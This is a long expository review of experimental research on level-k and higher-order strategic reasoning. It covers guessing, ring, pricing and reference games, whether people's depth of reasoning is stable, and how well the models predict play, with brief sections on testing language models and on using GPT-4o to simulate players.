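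The payoffs also affect which orders subjects appear to reach. In *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory* (2016), Jin repeated Kneeland's experiment with new payoffs. In Kneeland's games, the equilibrium actions were often those with the highest total payoffs, so a subject could find them without thinking about anyone else. Removing this feature made little difference to the distribution of orders. But when Jin made some of the best responses look unattractive, with low totals and a payoff of zero, many more subjects appeared to be at low orders. About 15 percent avoided dominated actions but did not fit any order, whereas Kneeland had classified over 95 percent of her subjects. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020) raises the more general worry that a game's structure can affect the order of rationality people show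 in it. A ring makes the chain of dependence easy to see, which may prompt people to follow it further than they would in other games.

A person with a low order may still be able to reason further. Suppose Player 2 is only 80 percent sure that Player 1 is rational, and thinks she may otherwise follow an odd rule of choosing c in the first game and b in the second. His best choices are then a and c. Kneeland's method would not count him as believing that Player 1 is rational, even though he has thought about how she will respond to the change. Friedenberg and colleagues looked for patterns like this in Kneeland's data and found that 47 percent of subjects at orders 1 and 2 had reasoned further than their order suggested.

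### Asking for beliefs as well as choices

In some games, people's choices show almost nothing about how many steps of reasoning they take. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so everyone from level 1 up defects. If the players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn them more in future rounds, but different levels may still choose the same plan. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) therefore used people's beliefs as well as their choices.

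The data came from 394 students who each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, a game had a 75 percent chance of continuing. At the start of each game, players chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each plan, and earned more for accurate reports.

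A level 0 player chooses among the ten plans at random. A level 1 player should therefore consider all ten equally likely, while a level 2 player should expect only plans that are good responses to random choice. When cooperation pays little, always defecting is the best response to both beliefs. Two students chose this plan but held different beliefs, which their choices alone would not have shown. One was certain that others would always defect, which fits level 2. The other thought that half would always defect and half would punish each defection twice, which fits neither level.

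Gill and Rosokha allowed for errors in both beliefs and choices, up to a loss of about 11 or 12 percent of the best possible payoff. They chose this tolerance because it let them assign the most people to exactly one level.

| Beliefs and choice fit | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

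Even with data on beliefs, about a third of the students in the first game fit both level 1 and level 2. Assigning them to whichever level their beliefs fit more closely puts 41.6 percent of all students at level 1 and 27.7 percent at level 2, which reverses the order in the table. It is therefore unclear from the data which level is more common among beginners. The data also cannot show how many people go beyond level 2, because Gill and Rosokha left out higher levels, which they considered implausible in such a complicated game. They note that in an earlier guessing game study by John Duffy and Nagel, 73 percent of players were at level 1 or 2 and fewer than 5 percent were at level 3.

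The shift towards level 2 is more robust, since it appears under both classifications. Among students who fit exactly one level, the chance of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first. It was also 9 points higher for each additional standard deviation in scores on a test of reasoning about visual patterns. Gill and Rosokha interpret the effect of experience as a move to higher-level reasoning. But by the last game, the students had watched 24 opponents play. A student who had often met defectors could have simply learned to expect defection, and would fit level 2 without having reasoned about why others defect. Such learning is harder to use as an explanation for the effect of test scores, which was about the same in the first and last games.

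### Testing language models

The training data of language models probably include many discussions of the standard games, so a model that asks for 19 in the 11–20 game may have learned the answer instead of working it out. Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the numbers in the 11–20 game and two other known games, and designed a new one. In the new game, five players in a ring choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each earns a large bonus for choosing a number exactly 3 below one neighbour's, or a small bonus for choosing one exactly 7 above the other's. From level 0 to level 9, the choices are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. They are all different, and a model cannot find them by subtracting the same number each time.

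Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 9 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and scored whether each model responded exactly one level higher. Sonnet did so in 41 to 54 percent of trials, depending on the game, and the other models did so in 71 to 93 percent. Sonnet tended to stop one step short against higher-level opponents, but it computed the individual best responses correctly. These scores measure whether a model can reason to a requested depth, whereas the experiments with people measure the depth people choose.

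The models did worse in most games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. With the most informative choices, they were still right in 81 to 91 percent of trials in the modified 11–20 game, but in at most 18 percent in an auction and under 3 percent in a bargaining game. Against a level 0 opponent, they needed only a single best response but often reasoned for several more steps.

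## Whether a person's depth of reasoning is stable, and what sets it

If an experiment puts Anna at level 2, that level may be a stable trait of hers or may only describe how she played that one game. Averages can hide the difference. Suppose half the players in a large guessing game are at level 1 and half at level 2. If everyone tossed a coin before each new game to decide which level to use, the average guess would stay about the same, but Anna's level in the first game would not help predict her choice in the second.

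Early evidence suggested that a person's level is stable. Stahl and Wilson estimated people's types from nine games, checked them against the same people's choices in three others, and classified 35 of 48 people as stable. Georganas, Healy and Weber point out in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015) that this test was lenient, because a person counted as stable if her choices in the three other games made it at least 15 percent likely that she still had the same type.

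### The same people in two families of games

Georganas and colleagues estimated players' levels separately in each game. They had 116 Ohio State University students play six two-person guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment and four new "undercutting games". In the first undercutting game, both players choose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by choosing 4 when the other chooses a number above 4, or by choosing exactly one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or below. Level 1 players choose 4, level 2 players choose 3 and level 3 players choose 2. In equilibrium, both players choose 1.

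| Comparison | Same level both times | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| Undercutting games and guessing games | 27% | 29% |

Levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, where 39 percent of students had the same level in all four. Only 6 percent had the same level in all six guessing games. Students' levels in the two types of game matched no more often than they would by chance.

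The students' rankings did not carry over from one family of games to the other either, although one student could have kept reasoning further than another even as their levels changed. In 25 percent of pairs, the student with the higher level in one family had the lower level in the other, and in 23 percent the order stayed the same. The rest tied at least once. In the guessing games, even the overall mix of levels varied, with 1 percent of students at level 0 in one game and 43 percent in another.

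Some of this instability may come from measurement error. Only 14 percent of the guesses exactly matched the predictions of level 1, 2 or 3 or equilibrium, compared with 49 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. A statistical model had to assign the rest to the most likely level, and the noise in those estimates would make even a fixed trait look unstable. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the difference in exact matches comes from the instructions. Costa-Gomes and Crawford explained the games at greater length and made people calculate best responses before they started, which may have prompted them to reason that way during the games.

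They conclude that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, which some games trigger and others don't. They also found that when they changed the payoffs of a guessing game to give players a dominant strategy, the guesses hardly changed and very few players chose that strategy. This supports their conclusion, because the players were probably not working out best responses to anyone.

### Reacting to one's own payoffs or to a rival's

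Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, used games in which a change of level can show up without a statistical estimate. Their 224 students made 20 choices without learning any results, each time picking a multiple of 10 from 110 to 200. The games came in five classes of four:

- a pricing game, in which the cheaper seller receives her full price and the other receives a share of it
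- an effort game, in which both players receive the lower of the two numbers, minus a share of their own number
- the traveler's dilemma, in which both receive the lower number, plus a reward for the player who chose it and minus a penalty for the other
- a version of the 11–20 game
- an auction in which both players pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize

Within a class, only one payoff figure for each player changed, and it was either 20 or 80. In the pricing game, this figure was the percentage of the lower price that a player received if the other undercut her.

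| Own share | Rival's share | Level 1 price | Level 2 price | Average price predicted | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 110 | 110 | 131 | 131 |
| 20% | 80% | 110 | 160 | 133 | 133 |
| 80% | 20% | 170 | 110 | 162 | 157 |
| 80% | 80% | 170 | 160 | 163 | 164 |

A level 1 player expects her rival to choose at random, so she looks only at her own share. If she will get 80 percent even when her rival undercuts her, she can set a high price without risking much. A level 2 player expects a level 1 rival, whose price depends on the rival's share. She charges 10 less than that price if she can, whatever her own share is. In the first three classes, level 3 players react to the same changes as level 1 players, and level 4 players to the same changes as level 2. Anyone with a fixed level above 0 should therefore react to her own payoffs or her rival's, but not both.

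Most people reacted to both. In a working paper based on the same experiment, Cooper and colleagues counted how many students behaved consistently in each of these three classes. On average, 56 percent moved in the direction that level 1 predicts both times their own payoffs changed, but only 20 percent did so and never reacted to their rival's payoffs as a level 2 player would. The equivalent figures for level 2 were 18 and 2 percent. Only one of the 224 students met the stricter standard for level 1 in all three classes, and nobody met it for level 2.

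This count probably exaggerates the inconsistency. A person can be counted as inconsistent because of a single careless choice or a slightly different kind of reasoning. For example, a cognitive hierarchy player with τ at 1.5 who always takes two steps would charge 110, 160, 170 and 160 in the four pricing games. Both payoffs affect her choices, although her depth of reasoning never changes.

Statistical models that allow for errors better estimate how often people really switched. In the online appendix to the published article, the main model of Cooper and colleagues puts 10 percent of students at level 1 throughout and nobody at level 2 throughout. Another 46 percent choose a new level for each class of games and keep it within the class, while 43 percent choose a new level for every game. A cognitive hierarchy version still puts 92 percent in these two switching groups. Fatigue probably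 doesn't explain the switching, because the auctions always came last and 98 percent of bids for the smaller prize still avoided the clearly bad options.

The averages were still easy to predict. For each class, the predicted price in the table comes from a model that gives everyone a fixed level and was fitted only to the other four classes. The model is wrong about individuals, but the mix of levels was similar enough across classes for its forecasts to be close. A model that lets people switch levels did about equally well.

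### Switching as a way to hedge

The working paper treated depth of reasoning as partly random, like many other choices people make. The published article instead explains the switching by ambiguity aversion, a dislike of situations in which one doesn't know the odds. Suppose Anna doesn't know whether her rival is at level 0 or level 1. She should make the level 1 choice against the first and the level 2 choice against the second. If she uses level 1 with probability θ, and thinks her rival is at level 0 with probability q, she chooses θ to maximise

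q × [θ × v(1,0) + (1 − θ) × v(2,0)]^η + (1 − q) × [θ × v(1,1) + (1 − θ) × v(2,1)]^η

Here v(k,l) is the payoff of a level k choice against a level l rival, relative to the worst of the four possible payoffs. The parameter η lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean a stronger dislike of ambiguity.

Suppose the right choice earns 100, the wrong one earns 0, and both q and η are 0.5. If Anna always uses the same level, the formula gives 0.5 × √100 = 5. If she tosses a coin, she expects to earn 50 against either kind of rival, and the formula gives √50, or about 7.1. She therefore prefers to toss a coin, although her expected earnings are the same. The best value of θ varies with the game's payoffs.

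This would explain why people switch levels even between nearly identical games. The model fits the data slightly worse than one that estimates how often people use each level, but it is also less flexible.

### Ability or beliefs

A person who stops at level 2 may be unable to go further, or she may expect everyone else to stop at level 1. One way to separate these explanations is to control her beliefs. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, had people play ring games and guessing games against computer players, and told them the computers were fully rational. A person who falls short of equilibrium against these computers can't be doing so because she expects a naive opponent. For comparison, people also played against choices other participants had made.

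People showed higher orders of rationality against the computers than against human choices, so their beliefs about others must have limited some people's reasoning. Their orders were also a little more stable against the computers, where about 38 percent had the same order in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than chance would predict. Against human choices, the share was no higher than chance.

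Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that strategic ability may be a lasting trait, which people's changing beliefs usually hide. The margin is small, though, and most people's order still changed. Changing beliefs also seem a poor explanation for why students in the study by Cooper and colleagues switched levels between two pricing games that differ in one number.

Other experiments varied the opponent. In a study by Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman (2012), which Chen and colleagues describe, people played against one another, against economics graduate students at New York University, or against players who chose at random, and their choices depended on whom they faced. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland found that nearly half of the people at orders 1 and 2 in Kneeland's ring games had reasoned further than those orders imply, which also suggests that many people stop because of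 their beliefs about their opponents.

But beliefs about other people can't explain mistakes in a game that a person plays against herself. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) had each participant choose both numbers in a two-player guessing game and paid her the sum of the two players' earnings. Choosing 0 twice would have earned her the most, yet 69 percent of participants didn't.

Jin (2021) tested directly whether people who behave like level-k players also think like them. In a version of the ring game where players move in sequence, Jin found that about half of the people at orders 2 and 3 had reached the limit of their ability. Ability seems to matter about as much as beliefs in Jin's games, although Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri suspected that beliefs are the main reason people stop reasoning further.

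If ability limits how far people reason, those who do better on tests of reasoning should reach higher levels, and several experiments have found this. Gill and Prowse (2016) gave people a 60-question test of reasoning about visual patterns, and those with higher scores reasoned more deeply in the games that followed. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, students who did well on a shorter version of the test used higher levels more often, but they were no less likely to switch between levels. Gill and Rosokha's results on repeated games also fit this pattern.

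The evidence is less consistent for other tests. Chen and colleagues found that people reasoned further if they did well on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, but found no clear link with short-term memory. Devetag and Warglien (2003) did find a link with memory, among 67 people who played against a computer that always played the equilibrium strategy. Georganas and colleagues gave people five quizzes, including one on general intelligence, but the scores mostly did not predict their levels. A correlation between test scores and levels doesn't prove that ability limits how far people reason, since people who reason well may instead form better beliefs about their opponents.

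### Weighing the cost of another step

A person could also stop because another step isn't worth the effort. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, turned this idea into a model. The k-th step of reasoning has a mental cost c(k), which depends on the person, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs of the game. She stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

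Suppose Anna's first four steps of reasoning take 1, 3, 6 and 10 units of effort, and each step is worth 4 units to her. She stops after two steps. If higher stakes make each step worth 8, she takes a third. She stops before the first step that takes more effort than it is worth, even if a later one would have been worthwhile.

This determines how far Anna understands the game, but her choice also depends on how far she thinks her opponent has reasoned. Alaoui and Penta use a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who choose the same number each get 10 extra, so the best response to 11 is 11 and the reasoning ends there. If Anna has taken three steps and thinks her opponent has taken two, she asks for 17. If she thinks he has taken only one, she expects him to ask for 19, so she asks for 18. If she thinks he reasons further than she does, she still asks for 17, because she has reasoned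 no further. Her choice can therefore depend on her ability, her beliefs and the stakes.

Alaoui and Penta claim only that people's understanding varies with the payoffs as if they had calculated what each step of reasoning was worth before taking it. Their model is therefore about how behaviour changes when the stakes or the opponents change. It doesn't assume that people actually do this calculation, so it doesn't face the obvious objection that nobody can know a step's worth in advance.

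In their experiment, they grouped people by field of study (humanities or mathematics and science) or by test score. Participants played against someone from their own or the other group, for a smaller or larger bonus. In some rounds, they played against choices that members of the other group had made when playing among themselves. Those choices did not depend on what the other group thought of the participant, so comparing these rounds with direct play against that group could show whether people consider what their opponents think of them.

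As the model predicts, people chose numbers that require more steps of reasoning when the bonus was larger and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent mattered more when the bonus was small. The results also matched the model's predictions about what people think their opponents believe about them.

The effect of the opponent is good evidence that people adjust to their opponent. The effect of the bonus is harder to interpret, because a larger bonus can lead to lower requests without any extra reasoning. Suppose Anna thinks her opponent will ask for 19 with probability 0.6 and for 20 with probability 0.4. With a bonus of 20, asking for 19 pays 33 on average and asking for 18 pays 30. With a bonus of 80, asking for 19 pays 57 and asking for 18 pays 66. She would switch from 19 to 18 even though her beliefs and understanding of the game haven't changed.

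Cooper and colleagues' version of the 11–20 game avoids this difficulty because they varied the rival's bonus separately from the player's own. A player who chooses 180 gets the bonus only if her rival chooses 190, which is itself an attempt to win the bonus. Among players whose own bonus was 80, 13 percent chose 180 when their rival's bonus was 20, and 25 percent did when it was 80. They seem to have realised that a rival with more to gain would be more likely to try for the bonus. In a level-k model with a random level 0, players at levels 1 to 3 would make the same choice in both cases, but the change fits Alaoui and Penta's idea that people consider how much reason others have to think.

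But incentives don't explain most of the switching between levels. In the working paper, Cooper and colleagues let the chance of using a higher level depend on how much more a person would earn by using it. People did use higher levels more often when these paid better, but they still switched about as much.

### Thinking time and brain activity

If each step of reasoning takes effort, people who take more steps should also take longer. Gill and Rosokha cite two studies that found this, by Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021) and by Gill and Prowse (2023). Georganas and colleagues mention an earlier study by Chong and coauthors (2005), in which people who thought for longer across 22 games tended to be at higher levels.

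These findings count against the idea that nearly everyone works out the whole game and then chooses a lower level to suit their opponents. If they did, people who made level 1 choices would have little reason to finish sooner. But we can't tell from the times why someone stopped. She may have got stuck, expected others to stop early, or decided that continuing wasn't worthwhile.

Brain imaging has a similar limitation. Coricelli and Nagel (2009) scanned people while they played guessing games, and found that players who reasoned at higher levels had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about other people's minds. This suggests that higher-level players are thinking about other people as well as doing more arithmetic. The study doesn't show whether lower-level players could have done the same against a cleverer opponent or for more money.

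## How well level-k models predict play in new games

A level-k model can forecast how a group will play in a new game if the mix of levels stays about the same, even if individuals change levels from game to game. Researchers test such forecasts by fitting a model to some games and scoring its predictions in others.

### Fitting and scoring

A level-k model gives an action a the probability

P(a) = s_0 × P_0(a) + s_1 × P_1(a) + s_2 × P_2(a) + …

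where s_k is the share of players at level k, and P_k(a) is the chance that a level k player chooses a. The likelihood of a data set is the product of these probabilities over all the choices in it. Researchers pick the shares and the amount of noise that make the likelihood as high as possible. Without any noise or level 0 players, one unexpected choice would have a probability of zero and would rule out the whole model.

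A model with more parameters can fit the data better just by matching noise. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) therefore split its games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and computed the likelihood of the choices in the tenth. It did this for each part in turn and repeated the procedure ten times with new splits. Within a data set, a model had the same rank on the fitted games as on the held-out games only 45 percent of the time.

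### How a wrong noise assumption shifts the levels

Suppose a game has three actions, A, B and C. A is best for level 1 players, B is best for level 2 players, and C is bad for both. A modeller assumes that everyone is at level 0, 1 or 2 and that only level 0 players choose at random.

| Actual players | Choose A, B, C | Estimated at level 0, 1, 2 | Actual average level | Estimated average level |
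|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half level 1, half level 2, all choosing at random 30% of the time | 45%, 45%, 10% | 30%, 35%, 35% | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| All level 1, with soft-max errors | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 1%, 72%, 26% | 1 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the modeller can explain the choices of C only by assuming that 30 percent of players are at level 0, so her estimate of the average level is too low. In the second row, level 1 players expect to earn 10 from A, 8 from B and 0 from C, and they choose by soft-max with λ = 0.5. They often choose B because it is nearly as good as A, and the modeller then mistakes them for level 2 players.

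More games would help with the second error, because a level 1 player's second-best action won't always be the level 2 choice. They wouldn't help with the first, because random errors and random level 0 players look the same in every game. Wright and Leyton-Brown had this problem with real data. Using a level-k model with random errors, they could conclude only that the share of level 0 players was probably between 1 and 42 percent.

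### Five models and ten data sets

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten studies. They compared level-k, cognitive hierarchy, quantal response equilibrium, noisy introspection and quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994. In quantal level-k, players are at level 0, 1 or 2, and those above level 0 choose actions by soft-max. Level 1 and level 2 players can differ in how noisy their choices are, and level 2 players can be wrong about how noisy level 1 players' choices are.

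Nash equilibrium gave the worst predictions overall. In 82 percent of the games, people chose actions that no equilibrium allows, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add random choice to the equilibrium predictions. In the best fit, random choice made up well over half of the prediction.

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted play about equally well. They predicted the pooled data better than the two models with soft-max noise but no fixed depth, though they did worse than those models in five of the individual data sets. Quantal level-k, which combines limited depth with soft-max noise, predicted the pooled data best, although some other model did significantly better in four of the ten studies.

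In the fitted quantal level-k model, level 2 players seemed to think that level 1 players were far noisier than they were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level 2 players were responding to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, as in a cognitive hierarchy. They therefore tried a quantal cognitive hierarchy model, in which all players are equally noisy and respond by soft-max to the true mixture of lower levels. When the shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, this model has only two parameters but predicts slightly better than quantal level-k.

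| Model | Parameters | Likelihood compared with random guessing | Same ratio per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10^90 | 1.16 |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10^109 | 1.20 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy (Poisson) | 2 | 10^110 | 1.20 |
| Best variant of quantal level-k | 7 | 10^113 | 1.21 |

The likelihood ratios are very large because each held-out part contains about 1,400 choices. For a single choice among three actions, random guessing assigns a probability of 33 percent to the action the person chose, while cognitive hierarchy typically assigns 39 percent and quantal level-k 40 percent. Quantal level-k's lead per choice is therefore modest, though no model could get close to 100 percent, because people choose differently in the same game.

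### Whether to set τ to 1.5

Camerer and colleagues' default of 1.5 for τ is too high for these games. For the cognitive hierarchy model without errors, Wright and Leyton-Brown found a probability of over 99 percent that τ lies between 0.70 and 0.76. An earlier version of their comparison, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2012), used nine data sets and estimated τ at 0.51 to 0.59. Only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 games gave an estimate near 1.5. Most of the games had three actions, which could make higher levels of reasoning hard to detect, but the estimate was lower still, at 0.22, in the four games with more than five actions.

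The estimate also depends on the noise assumption, as in the first row of the example. When players above level 0 can make soft-max errors, τ rises to 1.12, and the implied share of level 0 players falls from about 48 percent to 33 percent. For new games, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest starting with a τ of 1.12 and a λ of 0.20 for payoffs in cents. At that λ, a player is 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as one worth five cents less.

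### A level 0 that doesn't choose at random

A level 0 share of a third conflicts with the evidence Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri surveyed, in which the share was usually small or zero once the model had a separate term for errors. The larger share may mean that many people don't think about their opponents, or that the model is missing something else.

But non-strategic players need not choose at random. If an action always gives everyone a very low payoff, hardly anyone would choose it or expect others to. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, let level 0 players follow simple rules, such as choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff, the best possible payoff or the fairest outcome. They used a computer search to find a weighted combination of such rules, with four weights to estimate. This combination greatly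 improved the predictions of several models.

They excluded any rule that depends on how other players will pursue their own interests, since that would bring strategy into level 0. Keeping strategy out is harder when level 0 is more flexible. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) describe GameNet, which combines simple level-k reasoning with a neural network for level 0, as the best predictor of play in one-shot games. They warn that the network may be flexible enough to do strategic reasoning itself. If so, GameNet's accuracy would be weak evidence of how many steps of reasoning people take.

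### Games that level 1 gets wrong

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) took on the easier task of predicting the most common choice in games with three actions per player. In 86 laboratory games, level 1 was right 72 percent of the time. Cognitive hierarchy did no better, because its best-fitting version made the same predictions.

A decision tree, which predicts play from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about each action, was right 77 percent of the time. Fudenberg and Liang examined the nine games that only the tree predicted correctly. In one, the first action had a payoff of 45, 50 or 21, depending on the opponent's choice, and the third had a payoff of 40, 100 or 0. The third has the higher average, so level 1 players should choose it, and higher levels alternate between the second and third actions. But 81 percent of people chose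 the first, which is nearly as good on average and much safer. When Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the level 1 model, its accuracy rose to 79 percent, slightly above the tree's.

They then created 200 games with random payoffs and 200 games in which an algorithm predicted that level 1 with risk aversion would fail. In the random games, that model was right 92 percent of the time. In one of the games chosen by the algorithm, both players would earn 90, the highest payoff in the game, if they both chose the first action. Players at level 1 and above should choose the second action, because it pays slightly more against a random opponent and is the best response to itself. Yet 72 percent of people chose the first.

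This suggested another rule, which is to choose the equilibrium that is better for both players than any other.

| Rule | Laboratory games | Games designed to defeat level 1 | All 486 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 36% | 64% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 38% | 68% |
| Best equilibrium for both players | 38% | 65% | 56% |

A hybrid that uses each game's features to choose between the last two rules was right in 79 percent of all the games. Its main gains came in games with an attractive equilibrium that level 1 does not predict. Level 1's accuracy ranges from 36 percent to 87 percent (in the random games), depending on who chose the games. Fudenberg and Liang found it hard to say which games best represent real life.

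### What level-k leaves out

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictable behaviour the models miss. They collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player, and trained a neural network to predict from the payoffs how many people would choose each action. They then scored every model on a scale where 0 percent is random guessing and 100 percent is the network's accuracy on held-out games.

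| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with soft-max noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, same, with separate beliefs about the other player's noise | 86% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, same additions | 86% |
| Level 2, same, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, with both mixture and noise varying by game | 97% |

The best level-k models with fixed parameters therefore miss about 14 percent of the network's improvement over random guessing. Quantal response equilibrium does equally well without any limit on depth, so these data are weak evidence of how many steps people take. This is partly because each game has only two actions, so the levels can make at most two different choices in it.

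Letting noise vary by game recovers most of the missing accuracy, even when every player is modeled at level 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to complexity. Choices are noisier, meaning less sensitive to payoff differences, when a game needs more rounds of reasoning, when each option is much better against one move and much worse against the other, or when the two players' highest payoffs are very unequal. Choices are less noisy when one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff.

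They built an index of complexity from such features and tested it on 500 new games and about 1,000 new people. People took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games with a higher index, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. The features explained only a third of the variation in estimated noise. The neural network evidently captures other properties of these games that nobody has yet described.

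### Simulated players

Fitted models also need someone to translate each new game into actions, payoffs and a level 0. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used the language model GPT-4o for part of this work. They wrote instructions describing different degrees of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's results in the 11–20 game. They then checked the mixture against the variants of that game. Simulated players with irrelevant instructions, such as personality types, could match results from one version of the game but not others.

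For a broader test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the rules of the 11–20 game, drew 1,500 of them at random, and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, the level-k players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium.

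The first ratio shows that the level-k instructions helped, and the second shows that GPT-4o contributed something the standard formula lacks. What it contributed is unclear, because it may have drawn on anything it had learned about people. Equilibrium also predicted play in these games better than cognitive hierarchy did, perhaps because many of them had a dominant strategy.

### Bidding in auctions

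*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) uses level-k reasoning to explain two common mistakes, including the winner's curse. This occurs when the winner of an auction pays more than the object is worth because she didn't consider what she could infer from winning about other people's information.

Suppose Anna and Ben bid for the combined contents of their wallets. Each wallet holds between 0 and 10, all amounts are equally likely, and each person sees only their own. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. At level 1, Anna thinks Ben bids at random, so she infers nothing about his wallet from his bid. She expects it to hold 5, so she bids 5 more than she has. If Anna has 4, Ben has 2 and both are at level 1, they bid 9 and 7. Anna wins and pays 7 for contents worth 6. In equilibrium, each would bid twice what they have, and she would pay only 4.

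The other mistake is bidding too much when each bidder knows exactly what the object is worth to them. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only bidders, and the winner pays their own bid. If Anna expects Ben to bid randomly between 0 and 100, she should bid half of what the object is worth to her. This can be too much when low values are more common than high ones. For example, if each bidder's value has a √(v/100) chance of being below v, the equilibrium bid is a third of the bidder's value.

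But when all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the equilibrium bid is also half the bidder's value, and so is the bid at every higher level. Crawford and Iriberri's explanation of overbidding therefore doesn't apply to auctions with evenly spread values, which most experiments use. Overbidding in those auctions needs another explanation, such as risk aversion.

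## How many steps people take in reference games

Level-k and RSA models can both forecast a group's choices well without describing how any one player thinks. Frank and Goodman compared their RSA model only with average answers. They recruited 745 people online and showed each a single display of three objects that varied in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. A second group of 263 saw a word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. The other 276 supplied the prior by betting on which object the speaker meant by an unknown word.

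Frank and Goodman sorted the displays into seven kinds, according to how many objects shared each feature of the target, and set α to 1. Across these kinds, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average bets was 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The prior alone hardly predicted the listeners' bets, with a correlation of 0.19. Some predictions were trivial, since "blue" can't refer to a green object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100 percent, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

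### What an average can hide

In the game with the blue square, an L1 listener with α at 1 who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of 0.60. A group of listeners could match this prediction on average even if none of them bet 60 percent on the square. For example, one listener in five could be certain of the square while the other four see no difference between the blue objects and bet 50 percent. Repeated answers from the same person can distinguish this group from one in which everyone bets 60 percent, but each of Frank and Goodman's participants gave only one answer.

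Reasoning about the speaker also could not help listeners in most of the displays. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that the word fitted only one object in about a third of the displays, and that in about 40 percent such reasoning could not have narrowed the choice. Only about 17 percent resembled the game with the blue square, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object. A model that ignores the speaker therefore makes the same predictions as RSA for most of the displays, so a high correlation across all of them is weak evidence that listeners think about speakers.

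### A simple inference and a harder one

Some games separate listeners who reason a little from those who reason further. Suppose there are three faces. The first has only a mustache, the second has glasses and a mustache, and the third has a hat and glasses. The speaker can say "mustache", "glasses" or "hat". Before the speaker says anything, each face is equally likely to be the one the speaker means.

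A listener might imagine a speaker who chooses at random among the true words. This speaker always says "mustache" for the first face, because no other word is true of it, but says it only half the time for the second. On hearing "mustache", the listener gives the first face a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. "Glasses" is less helpful because the speaker says it half the time for the second face and half the time for the third, so each gets 0.50.

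A listener who imagines an informative speaker can interpret "glasses" more accurately, because the speaker would often say "hat" for the third face. With α at 1, she says "glasses" for that face a third of the time and for the second face half the time. The listener therefore gives the second face a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.60. His answer to "mustache" is still 0.67, because both words for the second face fit two faces and the speaker has no reason to prefer either.

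| Speaker the listener imagines | First face, after "mustache" | Second face, after "glasses" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random among true words | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Informative, with α at 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

As with "some" and "not all", the number of steps depends on where the chain starts. "Mustache" takes one step from a literal speaker but two from a literal listener, because a speaker has to respond to that listener first. "Glasses" takes two steps from a literal listener and three from a literal speaker.

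The game with the blue square contains only the harder kind of inference. Every object in it has exactly two true words, one for its colour and one for its shape. A listener who imagines a speaker choosing at random between them therefore learns nothing from her choice beyond the word's literal meaning. He has reasoned one step about the speaker, but he gives the same answers as a literal listener.

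### Types of listener and speaker

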